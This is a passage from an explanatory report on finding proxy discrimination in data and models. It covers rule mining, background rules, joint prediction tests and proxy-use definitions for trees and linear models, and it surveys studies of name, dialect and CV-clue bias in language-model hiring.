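The search produces rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this outcome". Suppose 40 of a lender's 1,000 applicants rent their home and want a car loan, and the lender refused 10 of them. The rule is "if an applicant rents and wants a car loan, then the lender refuses". Its support is the share of all records that match the whole rule, which is 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Its confidence is the share of people meeting the conditions who had that outcome, which is 10 of 40, or 25%.

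Now suppose that 8 of the 40 are women and that the lender refused 5 of the 8. Adding "woman" to the conditions raises the confidence from 25% to 62.5%. The ratio between the two is the extended lift:

extended lift = confidence with the group added / confidence without it = 62.5% / 25% = 2.5

The analyst sets a threshold, such as 2, and lists every rule that reaches it. The measure understates the gap between women and everyone else, because the 25% refusal rate includes the women. The lender refused 5 of the other 32 applicants, or 16%, so the refusal rate for women was four times as high.

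The context is the set of conditions other than the group. A lender could treat women and men alike on average and still refuse most older women who want car loans, and nobody would find this without looking at that context.

Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, tried the method on records of 1,000 German bank customers with good or bad credit ratings. Among customers who wanted to buy a used car, 16.5% had a bad rating, but every woman over 52 who was not single had one. The extended lift was 6.06, although this group contained only three women.

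An analyst has to check both outcomes, because a small relative difference in approvals can mean a large relative difference in refusals. In another context in the same data, 84.6% of women who were not single had a good rating, compared with 96.3% of everyone, a lift of 0.88. But 15.4% of these women had a bad rating, compared with 3.7% of everyone, a lift of more than 4.

The search can cover every reasonably common combination because it skips the rare ones. If only two customers share three characteristics, adding a fourth can't raise that number, so the program skips every longer combination that includes those three. With a minimum support of 1%, Ruggieri and colleagues obtained 1.45 million rules that mentioned a protected group. Once the common combinations were available, extracting the rules and calculating their lifts took less than a minute on an ordinary computer. Lowering the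 minimum to 0.3%, or three people, produced 20 million rules and took about 11 minutes.

Nobody can read 20 million rules, so the team's DCUBE tool stores them in a database that analysts can query (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010). An analyst might ask for every context in which at least 30 women applied and their refusal rate was twice the average.

Many of the strongest rules are probably coincidences. One German rule, with an extended lift of 9, concerned 18 people with large savings and one to four years in their current job. Two of them had bad ratings, and those two were also the only ones over 52. If age had nothing to do with the ratings, the chance of this would be 1 in 153, and a search through millions of rules will find many such coincidences. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, added significance tests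 for this reason.

A statistically significant gap may still be explained by another column in the database. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men to graduate study, largely because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu, 2018) describes a tool that searches for such explanations and found the one in the Berkeley case automatically. People still have to judge whether the explanation justifies the gap.

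### Background rules for data without the group

These rules need a column for the protected group. If the data have none, the analyst can add a background rule that links a neutral attribute to the group, using another source such as a census.

Suppose a lender refused 25% of applicants across a city but 95% in one neighbourhood, where 80% of applicants belong to group A. Of every 100 applicants in the neighbourhood, the lender approved 5, and 80 belong to group A. Even if all 5 approved applicants were in group A, the lender refused 75 of the group's 80 applicants, or 93.75%. The group's refusal rate in the neighbourhood is therefore at least 3.75 times the city rate.

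In general, if *r* is the refusal rate in the neighbourhood and *g* is the group's share of applicants there, then

lowest possible refusal rate for the group = (*g* + *r* − 1) / *g*

The formula is informative only if *g* and *r* add up to more than 1. With a refusal rate of 50% and a group share of 80%, the lower limit is 37.5%. With a refusal rate of 40% and a share of 60%, the limit is zero. The method therefore works best for blatant redlining and works poorly for milder forms.

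The 3.75 also compares group members in one neighbourhood with the whole city. It doesn't show that they fared worse than their neighbours, since the lender may have refused all 20 of the others. A claim about the group across the city needs one more number, *h*, the share of the group's applicants who live in that neighbourhood:

lowest possible refusal rate across the city = *h* × (*g* + *r* − 1) / *g*

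If only 10% of them live there, the limit falls to 9.4%, which is well below the average of 25% and so provides no evidence of worse treatment. The limit exceeds the average only if more than about 27% of them live there.

Ruggieri and colleagues tested the formula on the German data by hiding the protected characteristics. In one context, being 30 or younger was a proxy for being a woman who was not single. The formula implied that these women's rate of bad ratings was at least 3.19 times the average, and the true figure was 3.37.

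They also worked out a rule for characteristics with only two values. Suppose that in some context half the people are foreign workers and the rest are German citizens. If 90% of the whole group have good ratings, including every citizen, then 80% of the foreign workers must have good ratings, and their rate of bad ratings is twice the average. The analyst needs only the favoured group's results and the size of the other group.

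Background rules can reveal combined proxies too. In a bank's records of 827 loans, Ruggieri and colleagues looked at clients with loans of 31 to 42 months in districts with high crime and unemployment. About 6% of these clients had trouble repaying, compared with 25% of those whose district had only one or two towns. Everyone in this smaller group was over 56, and it included 80% of the clients over 56 in the larger group. The number of towns was therefore a proxy for age, but only in combination with the other conditions. By the formula above, the older clients had trouble at least 3.3 times as often as average. The paper gives 4.2, but that is the ratio for clients in districts with one or two towns, not for all the older clients. The team found no pattern this strong when it required a support of 1%, or about eight clients, so this one must involve very few people.

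The main practical problem is getting background rules that are detailed enough. For the German data, Ruggieri and colleagues simulated an ideal set by extracting rules from the hidden columns. With a minimum support of 0.3%, this gave 24.2 million background rules, though they estimated that an analyst would have a few thousand in practice. Using the full set, they found 390 rules with a lift of at least 4, counting whichever outcome had the higher lift. When they allowed only background rules with three conditions or fewer, the highest lift they could infer was 2.45, and two rules reached it. Census tables are usually closer to this restricted set.

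### Functional dependencies

A functional dependency is a rule that the value in one column determines the value in another, as a full postcode determines the town. Database programmers already catch errors with software that finds these dependencies. Later methods use the same idea to look for bias. They accept approximate dependencies, which have a few exceptions, and some look for dependencies that hold only for particular values.

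The size of the error is the share of records someone would have to delete to make the dependency exact. In Adult, the income dataset, the rule "relationship determines sex" needs 11,136 deletions out of 48,842 records, or 23%, mostly because categories such as "own child" include both sexes. Few analysts would accept a dependency with that much error. But the rule "husband determines male" needs only one deletion among 19,716 husbands. As with single-variable tests, a search that tests only whole columns can miss the individual values that are the strongest proxies.

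Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use exact logic instead. They start from constraints that hold for everyone in the data and call a variable a proxy if, in some context, its value lets one deduce the protected characteristic. In the German credit data, they found no woman who was both single and borrowing for a car, so anyone in this dataset who fits both descriptions must be a man.

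The deduction is easy to explain, which is an advantage over a correlation. But the constraint describes only 1,000 records. Single women do take out car loans, and one new customer could break it. Approximate dependencies are safer because they allow exceptions, as long as the analyst also checks how many people each one covers.

### Predicting the group from all the other variables

Instead of listing combinations, an analyst can ask how much all the inputs together reveal. The test has four steps:

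1. Remove the protected characteristic from the inputs and make it the target.
2. Train a model on part of the data to predict it from everything else.
3. Calculate the AUC on records that the model has not seen.
4. If the AUC is high, find out which inputs are responsible.

Ceccon and colleagues did this for eight pairs of dataset and characteristic. On each pair they also ran the experiment described earlier for Adult and Folktables, falsely relabelling some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases in the training data. The gap in the table below is the percentage-point difference between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups in the share of positive cases the model correctly identified.

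| Dataset | Characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Gap with original labels | Gap with a fifth relabelled | Gap with all relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Adult (income) | Marital status | 0.989 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime (US communities) | Race | 0.985 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult (income) | Sex | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | Skin type | 0.895 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
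| German credit | Age | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Compas (reoffending) | Race | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables (employment) | Race | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The pattern is clear at high and low AUCs. In the four pairs with an AUC above 0.9, relabelling every positive case widened the gap by 27 to 47 points. In the two pairs with an AUC below 0.7, the gap changed by at most 4 points, which was not statistically significant. This fits the earlier explanation that the inputs must separate the groups for a model to confine the error to one of them.

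With weak proxies, as in Folktables, Compas and the German data, the gap stayed smaller partly because the false labels made the models miss more positive cases in the advantaged group too, so a small gap is not necessarily a good sign.

Ceccon and colleagues compared false labels with leaving people out of the training data, which many researchers regard as a major cause of unfairness. Even removing the disadvantaged group altogether significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight pairs, sex in Adult and sex in the X-rays. When a fifth of the labels were false, leaving the group out sometimes did less harm than including it. For marital status in Adult, the gap was 13 points smaller when the group was left out.

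Eight pairs are a small sample, and the original labels may already contain bias. But the result gives organisations a practical reason to run the joint test early. A high AUC (the paper gives no cut-off) means any systematic error in the labels could mostly affect one group, so the organisation should examine its target especially carefully.

### What the joint test can miss

The AUC depends on the kind of model that makes the prediction. For the tabular datasets, Ceccon and colleagues report results from logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. This can miss inputs that predict group only in combination, as in the earlier example of two cities divided by a river. Group A lives mostly on the north bank in one city and the south bank in the other, so city or bank alone gives almost no information about group. A logistic regression on the two would have an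 AUC of only 0.55, while a decision tree, which can treat the bank differently in each city, would reach 0.88. Ordinary logistic regression may therefore have understated the proxies in Folktables and Compas. The safest choice is a model at least as flexible as the one the organisation uses for its decisions.

The AUC is also an average, so a small set of people whose membership is obvious, like the credit union's customers in the earlier example, barely affects it.

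Removing one column and retraining the model can fail to reveal which inputs are responsible for a high AUC. If postcode and telephone area code carry the same information, removing either one barely changes the result, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing related columns together avoids this, but someone has to know that they are related.

Weerts and colleagues suggest using subgroup discovery, a family of methods that search for descriptions of people among whom a variable is unusually revealing. Checking every description soon takes too much computation, so programs often use a shortcut such as beam search, which keeps only the most promising short descriptions and adds conditions to those. In the river example, neither "East City" nor "north bank" looks promising alone, so a beam search could discard both before trying them together. Rule mining would find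 the pair because it keeps every common combination, even if its parts look unpromising.

### Expert and automated search on the Adult data

The Adult dataset is useful for comparison because two of the automated methods have been tried on it and its columns are easy to understand. No expert panel reviewed it for this purpose, so the expert's list here is only a reasonable guess.

Someone who knew the US labour market would probably list relationship, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours as proxies for sex. For race, they would list country of birth and perhaps education, because access to college has been unequal.

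Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for the six categorical columns:

| Column | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 0.271 | 0.017 |
| Marital status | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| Occupation | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| Type of employer | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Education | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Country of birth | 0.002 | 0.094 |

The ranking mostly matches the expert's judgment, with relationship first for sex and country of birth first for race. The exception is education, which has the lowest score for race, so flagging it as a proxy would have been a false alarm in this dataset. But there is no obvious cutoff score above which a variable should count as a proxy.

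Sharma applied the distributional proxy test to the same data, with a required Bayes factor of 19. It flagged 16 values in three columns:

| Group | Flagged values |
|---|---|
| Male | Husband |
| Female | Wife; work in private household service |
| Black | Born in Jamaica or Haiti |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Born in the Philippines, China, India, Vietnam, Taiwan, Japan, Hong Kong, Thailand or "South" (probably South Korea) |
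| Other race | Born in the Dominican Republic or Ecuador |
| White; American Indian | None |

The expert's list would have included all three columns, so the test mainly adds detail. It shows that the problem lies in a few values, which the organisation may be able to merge or drop while keeping the rest of the column. Household service, for example, accounts for only 242 people, 94% of them women, and someone reading through a long list of occupations could easily miss it.

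The test also avoids a misleading result from mutual information. If an analyst scores each country separately, birth in the United States has higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than any of the nine flagged birthplaces. Only 1% of the 43,832 people born there belong to the group, compared with 3% of the whole dataset, so being born there is weak evidence that someone is not in the group. It outscores the flagged birthplaces, which give strong evidence about a few people, because it applies to so many.

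Some of the flags need interpretation. Only 20% of the people born in the Dominican Republic were in the "other race" group, but that group is so rare in the data that this birthplace still passed the threshold. Of the 92 people born in Japan, 39 were not recorded as Asian, perhaps because some were children of Americans stationed there. The test left out Cambodia and Laos, which had fewer than 30 people each, but both would have passed the threshold, and a reviewer would almost certainly include them.

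The joint test also estimates how much information about sex the other columns add to the obvious proxies. From the published counts, the relationship column alone predicts sex with an AUC of about 0.86, while Ceccon and colleagues reached 0.935 with all the inputs. Sex is almost certain for husbands and wives, who make up 45% of the records. For everyone else, the remaining columns together add some information, even though few of their values would stand out individually.

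A careful reviewer could also notice that the data contain 19,716 husbands but only 2,331 wives, which none of these methods would flag. That ratio is implausible for the United States in 1994, even if fewer wives than husbands had jobs. It explains why 89% of people listed as married and living with a civilian spouse are men. Marital status therefore predicts sex much better here than it would among a typical lender's customers. Weerts and colleagues note that a proxy in one dataset may not be a proxy in the wider population, and vice versa.

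### Coverage, cost, reasons and false alarms

The methods have different blind spots, which is the best argument for using more than one.

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss | What a reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Variables with a known meaning or history | Combinations and rare values | A reason |
| Test of each value | Rare values that reveal a group | Combinations | A value, a group and a strength |
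| Rule mining | Common combinations and unequal decisions | Patterns below the minimum support | A readable rule with its counts |
| Joint prediction | The total effect of many weak proxies | Small sets of people | One number |

Automatic search has the clearest advantage in coverage when the data have no meaningful columns. An expert can review a list of loan variables but not the pixels of an X-ray, from which a model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.998. Experts do better when the database lacks the necessary information, such as the fact that a school used to admit only boys.

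Rule mining needs little computing, as its run times suggest. Most of the effort goes into obtaining data on protected characteristics and dealing with the results. At five minutes each, reviewing the 390 strongest rules that Ruggieri and colleagues inferred would take about four working days. That is slower than reading a list of a few dozen variables, but much faster than checking every pair of 1,000 inputs by hand.

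Experts are much better than an automated search at giving reasons. A mined rule is readable, but it only describes what happened to certain people. It can't show whether the lender had a good reason to refuse them, or why the neighbourhood and the group overlap. A lender that has to defend a variable to a regulator needs that explanation, and so does an applicant who wants to challenge it.

Both approaches raise false alarms, for different reasons. Automated searches raise them because they make so many comparisons. Weerts and colleagues warn that the number of possible tests grows exponentially once analysts include combinations of variables and subgroups within protected groups. Statistical corrections and fresh data can remove many of these errors. Experts raise false alarms when they assume that a general association also holds in the data at hand, as with education and race in the Adult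 dataset. A quick calculation is usually enough to check whether it does.

Missed proxies are harder to deal with because nobody knows how many there are. In the Dutch student-grant case, reviewers overlooked the effect of a few simple variables for years, so an expert's approval is weak evidence by itself. An automated search that finds no proxies is also weak evidence if the group data are unreliable or the search could not detect combinations of variables.

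### Where automated search still needs people

People have to decide which groups to protect before the search begins, and that choice affects what the search finds. An organisation that checks only race and sex, for example, will not find discrimination based on disability. Ruggieri and colleagues first looked for bad ratings among women, older people and foreign workers. They then reran the search for single men and people in their forties to see whether the bank had favoured anyone.

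People also need to supply facts that the database lacks. For the school that once admitted only boys, Weerts and colleagues suggest adding a column for "attended when the school was single-sex". This column would reveal sex almost perfectly, but someone has to know the school's history to create it. With enough former pupils in the data, a flexible model might learn the pattern from the school's name and the graduation year, though it could not explain the pattern.

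Location data are a more difficult case because the database holds only coordinates. Some advertising systems can locate a phone to the nearest metre, precise enough to tell the men's toilets from the women's in the same building or to identify visits to a mosque. To test whether the coordinates reveal sex or religion, an analyst may have to add a detailed map, and must first think of doing so.

The settings require judgement as well. With a minimum support of 1%, the search misses a community that makes up 0.5% of applicants, while a minimum of 0.3% produced millions of extra rules in the German data. Someone also has to set the limit for extended lift or the Bayes factor.

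A language model could help with the written part of this work by reading 1,000 column descriptions in minutes, suggesting what each might reveal and drafting questions for the reviewers. But a fluent explanation could make a wrong guess look well founded, and language models can have biases of their own. Sharma cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that these models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English because of their dialect alone. An organisation should therefore test the model on data whose proxies are already known, and count both the proxies it misses and the columns it wrongly flags.

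### A joint procedure

A workable procedure lets experts and automated tests search separately at first, then uses each to check the other:

1. **List suspicions first.** People who know the field, ideally including some of those affected, write down possible proxies and their reasons. They do this before seeing any test results, so that the results don't narrow their attention.
2. **Fix the settings.** Someone outside the modelling team chooses the groups, the limits and the smallest number of people that a result must cover.
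3. **Divide the data.** Analysts use one half to search and keep the other half to confirm what they find.
4. **Test every value.** This identifies single proxies, including rare ones. Reviewers look separately at values with too few people for a reliable result.
5. **Run the joint test with a flexible model.** If its AUC is much higher than that of the best single variable, the inputs contain more information about the group than the single proxies explain.
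6. **Search for combinations.** Analysts mine rules that predict the group, and also rules that link the group to past refusals. They keep the rules that hold up in the second half of the data.
7. **Review both lists together.** Experts explain each confirmed flag or say that they can't. They also revisit their own suspicions that no test supported, in case the data lacked the necessary column or contained too few people.
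8. **Add what was missing and repeat.** A new column, such as the single-sex school, goes back through the same tests. The organisation repeats the procedure whenever its inputs or customers change substantially.

Because the first two searches are separate, their overlap gives a rough idea of how many proxies both have missed. Suppose the experts found 12 proxies that later checks confirmed, the automated tests found 20, and 8 were on both lists. Together they found 24. The tests caught 8 of the experts' 12, or two thirds. If they caught the same share of all proxies, there would be 30 in total, and about 6 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the two searches miss proxies independently, which is optimistic here because a subtle combination of rare values is hard for both to find. The number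 still undiscovered is therefore probably higher than 6.

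## Checking whether a trained model uses the proxies it is given

The tests so far show what a model's inputs could reveal about a group, but not whether the model relies on that information. An auditor can check this by examining what the parts of the trained model compute.

### Proxy use in a decision tree

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a model as a program made of smaller calculations. They say a model uses a proxy if one of those calculations is strongly associated with the protected characteristic and also influences the final output.

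Some uses of postcode pass this test. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants from the suburbs and refuses those from city centres, and people in both demographic groups are equally likely to live in a suburb. The full postcode may reveal a person's group, but the model uses it only to distinguish suburbs from city centres, which does not reveal the group.

The definition can also catch a model that hides what it does. Take the bank with 500 applicants from group A, 80% of them in North, and 500 from group B, 80% of them in South. Half of the applicants are keen to borrow and half are only enquiring, whatever their group or postcode. The bank uses this tree, adapted from an example by Datta and colleagues:

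- In North, approve keen applicants and refuse the others.
- In South, refuse keen applicants and approve the others.

The bank approves 50% of each group, so comparing overall approval rates shows no difference. But among keen applicants, it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Most of the approvals for group B go to people who probably won't take the loan.

To find the fault, an auditor measures each part of the tree in two ways. The association measure is a version of mutual information:

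association = 1 − [H(part | group) + H(group | part)] / H(part, group)

H is uncertainty, in bits. H(part | group) is the uncertainty about the part's result once the person's group is known, and H(part, group) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 0 if the part's result and the group are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For the postcode test, H(part | group) and H(group | part) are each 0.72 bits and H(part, group) is 1.72 bits, so the association is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72)/1.72 = 0.16.

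A part's influence is the chance that a random person's decision changes when we replace the part's result for them with its result for another random person and leave everything else alone. Two random applicants live in different postcodes half the time, and in this tree switching the postcode always reverses the decision, so the influence is 0.5.

| Part of the tree | Association with group | Influence on the decision |
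|---|---|---|
| Postcode test | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Keenness test | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whole tree | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the postcode test scores above zero on both measures. The auditor still needs a threshold for each one. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a flagged use is acceptable, since a business may have a good reason to use a proxy.

The association has to hold in both directions because, with enough inputs, almost any model's data will predict the group, and a rule against inputs that predict it would forbid most machine learning. Requiring the group to also predict the part of the model being checked narrows the search to the calculation that reveals the group. If only the last digit of a ZIP code reveals race, for example, the proxy is the last digit, not the whole code.

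More strangely, whether a model meets the definition depends on how the program is written. Suppose a model approves members of group A when a fair coin lands heads and members of group B when it lands tails. This model plainly uses group. But suppose an earlier program had recorded only whether each applicant's coin landed on the side required for their group. A second model could make exactly the same decisions from that record, which reveals nothing about group.

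Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once:

- A model that relies on the protected characteristic has proxy use.
- Replacing the characteristic with something that predicts it perfectly doesn't change the verdict.
- Adding an input that the model ignores doesn't change it either.
- A model whose inputs carry no information about the characteristic has no proxy use.

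They therefore examine the written steps of the program. The price is that two programs with identical decisions can get different verdicts.

### What the search found in real trees

The search calculates both measures for each part of the program. Datta and colleagues removed sex from Adult, the income dataset, and trained a decision tree that a bank might use to approve loans. The tree's first question was about relationship status, which tests of the data had already flagged as a proxy, and it scored high on both measures.

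They also wrote a repair procedure that replaces part of the tree with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least. On the Adult dataset, it kept the relationship question and replaced a question about education further down one branch, which was enough to bring the relationship question's influence below the threshold.

Another test used the promotion exam behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about 118 firefighters in New Haven. The whole decision rule had an association of 0.044 with minority status, compared with 0.051 for its lieutenant branch and 0.060 for its captain branch. Everyone who qualified for promotion to lieutenant was white. Examining the branches separately did reveal stronger associations than the overall figure showed, but with so few people, such small differences could easily be chance.

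In a Japanese credit dataset, the strongest association was only 0.020. It was with a question about whether the applicant was jobless, which a lender could probably justify asking.

The same method works for privacy. A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), starts with the example of Target, a retailer criticized in 2012 for using customers' shopping to predict which of them were pregnant. A retailer can hardly avoid holding data that would allow this inference, so the paper requires only that the retailer's systems "simulate ignorance" by not acting on it.

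The method needs the model's full code, data on the protected characteristic and an operator who isn't trying to evade it. It can miss many different parts of the model that each have little influence but together have a lot. It is also slow on big models, which was one reason for designing a version for linear regression.

### Searching a linear model

A linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It has no branches to inspect, so Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a part as any sum that includes some fraction of each term:

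part = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

The βs are the model's weights, and each α is a number from 0 to 1. Association is the squared correlation between the part and the protected characteristic. Influence is the part's variance divided by the variance of the model's score.

The fractions matter because the strongest proxy may include only a fraction of a term. Suppose a score is 2X₁ + X₂, where the two inputs have equal variance, are uncorrelated with each other, and each have a correlation of 0.6 with group. Each term alone has an association of 0.36, and the whole score has an association of 0.65. But X₁ + X₂, which includes half of the first term and all of the second, has an association of 0.72 and an influence of 0.4.

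There are infinitely many such parts, but they can be searched geometrically. Each variable is represented as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, and the correlation between two variables sets the angle between their arrows. A part's influence depends only on the length of its arrow, and its association depends only on the angle between its arrow and the arrow for group membership. The parts with a strong enough association lie inside a cone around the group arrow or around the arrow pointing the opposite way.

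Standard software can search a cone like this very quickly if the quantity to maximise is a weighted sum. Length isn't a weighted sum, so Yeom and colleagues instead maximise an overestimate, the lengths of the separate terms added together, which is never less than the length of their sum. If even the overestimate is below the influence threshold, the model has no proxy that strong. If it reaches the threshold, the model might have one, and the analyst has to calculate the true influence of the part that the search returned. The searches that Yeom and colleagues ran took less than a second.

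An organisation may be able to justify one of the inputs, such as previous convictions in a model of reoffending. Yeom and colleagues allow for one exempt variable. They excuse a proxy if it meets two conditions:

1. What remains after removing the exempt variable is no longer a proxy.
2. The proxy isn't much more strongly associated with the group than the exempt variable is by itself.

The second condition is there because an input that is uncorrelated with race can still make an exempt variable a stronger proxy for it. The input might cancel out the part of the exempt variable that is unrelated to race, leaving a nearly perfect proxy.

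Yeom and colleagues tried this on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model, so they fitted their own to the published scores of 290,085 people. Their model explained about 80% of the variation in those scores. Its proxies for race were weak, and no part whose association with race was at least 0.04 had an influence above 0.05. Gang membership accounted for much of the proxy use they found, and once they exempted it, every remaining proxy had an association below 0.033. Whether a police record of gang membership deserves an exemption is contestable.

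Their second model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 census and police variables. They measured race as the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. This measure had an association of 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions. One proxy combined 58 inputs and had an association of 0.85 with race, compared with 0.73 for the strongest single variable. Exempting one variable made little difference, because related variables could take its place.

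The same model contained a part with an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the final score. This was possible because other terms cancelled most of that variation. The result is awkward for the definition, because a part with high influence may hardly change anyone's score if the rest of the model cancels it.

Examining the parts of a model can reveal bias that comparing average scores would miss. Suppose a police force adjusts a biased risk model by lowering some Black residents' scores until the racial averages match. The other Black residents are no better off. The model still contains the biased calculation, and a search for proxy use would find it.

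### Explaining a single decision

Both of those methods describe a model's behaviour across a population. Sonna and Grastien, whose logical definition of a proxy appeared earlier with the German credit data, start from the model's decision about one person and look for a set of facts that guarantees it.

The procedure begins with everything in the person's record and drops one fact at a time. If some other value of that fact could change the decision, the fact goes back in. For one applicant with ten yes/no facts, Sonna and Grastien kept four: her age, account balance, loan length and reason for borrowing. Anyone who shares those four gets the same good rating, so her sex did not affect her rating.

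Another applicant, whom Sonna and Grastien call Yahya, also got a good rating. The explanation for his rating was his age, savings and loan length, and that he was single and borrowing for a car. It doesn't include sex either, and changing only his recorded sex would not change the decision. But the dataset contains no single woman borrowing for a car, so the explanation fits only men. They count this as proxy discrimination.

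The deduction depends on what they call background knowledge, meaning the rules that hold for all real applicants. They prove that if those rules don't mention the protected characteristic, no variable can count as a proxy for it, because nothing follows about a person's sex from rules that never refer to sex. So an organisation that has deleted sex from its records and has no outside facts about it will find no proxies with this method, however many its model uses.

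Two models can provably make the same decision about every real applicant and still get different results on the usual test, which changes only the protected characteristic and checks whether the decision changes. For example, the models might disagree only about single women borrowing for a car, when the data contains no such applicants. A model can therefore fail the test because of how it would treat people who don't appear in the data, and it can pass while relying on a perfect proxy.

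Despite the proxy, Sonna and Grastien conclude that Yahya's decision was fair. A woman with the same age, savings and loan length who isn't single would also get a good rating, and they treat the two applicants as equivalent. Their conclusion depends on the quality of this matching, which the analyst has to supply. They demonstrated the method on a small model with yes/no inputs, so it is unclear how useful it would be for larger systems.

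### Names, dialect and wording as proxies

None of this is easy to apply to a language model that reads job applications. A CV has no postcode column to delete, and almost anything in its text can carry information about the writer. The model also has billions of weights instead of a short list of steps.

Hofmann and colleagues reported an early example, the dialect effect discussed above, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They never gave the models the speaker's race. The models' explicit statements about African Americans differed from their associations with African American English, so a check for openly racist output would have missed the prejudice.

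Reference letters carry similar signals. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Wan and colleagues in which letters written by language models used warmer and less achievement-oriented language for women than for men. Deleting names and pronouns would not remove this difference.

Most experiments on hiring have used names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for real US job adverts. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The models answered yes or no to interviewing each applicant.

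The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. All thirteen later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8. With only one model from 2023, it is hard to be sure that the whole industry changed direction, but the later results are consistent across eight developers.

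The average gap can be small even when names change many of a model's decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Every later model gave the two profiles different answers because of the name in at least 547 of the pairs, or 2.3%, and one did so in 3,643.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) identify a likely reason for the newer pattern: post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a model to human preferences. They compared ten models before and after this stage. They stated applicants' characteristics outright, so the study didn't test proxies. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black applicants roughly five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled applicants. In one model family with public training data, disability received less attention than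 race or sex.

### Signals that survive anonymisation

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested in Singapore whether employers can avoid this by removing names from CVs. They wrote 100 CVs without names and made 40 versions of each, differing only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested a man or woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. The job adverts didn't ask for any of the languages.

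The models they tested could identify both characteristics easily. On the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, they reached at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for sex. The two depended on different clues. Without the languages, the F1 score of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 0.97 to 0.13 for ethnicity. Its score for sex built up gradually as the CV gained more sections:

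| Information in the CV | F1 for sex |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.47 |
| Plus activities | 0.77 |
| Plus volunteering | 0.86 |
| Plus hobbies | 0.98 |

This is a combined proxy in ordinary prose.

The clues also affected outcomes. Across 18 models, the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6 to 7 percentage points on average, both in head-to-head comparisons and in how often a group's CVs got the top score for a job. Chinese men usually came first, and Malay and Indian women were disproportionately near the bottom.

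That seems to conflict with the American results, where newer models tended to favour women and minorities. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that developers have trained models to respond carefully to familiar signals such as American names, and have paid less attention to less familiar ones such as Malay drumming groups.

Tan and colleagues chose obvious stereotypes as clues, and volunteers who saw all of them identified the intended ethnicity every time. The gaps therefore measure how vulnerable the models are to strong signals, not rates of discrimination against real applicants. Some clues may also be relevant to the job, as a robotics club suggests technical interest as well as a male applicant. To check this, the researchers changed only the language in some CVs, and the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tried.

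Other experiments also face the difficulty that a proxy can convey more than race or sex. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) adds awards and roles in organisations that hint at race or sex but are also relevant to the applicant's profession. Even a name can suggest class or age as well as race, so *Bias in the Tails* (2026) treats its race and sex labels as descriptions of the name, not of any real person.

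All of these designs keep qualifications the same within each pair. This isolates the effect of a name or hobby, but it also prevents the experiments from detecting unfairness in how a model weighs qualifications, such as a penalty for career breaks that falls mostly on women.

### Prompts, explanations and internal edits

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no racial gap when they used such instructions with short, generic prompts. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to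 9 points.

The company in that test was Meta, whose description mentions people "from all backgrounds". Removing the language about diversity made little difference. Asking commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Finding no gap with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that there will be none with another.

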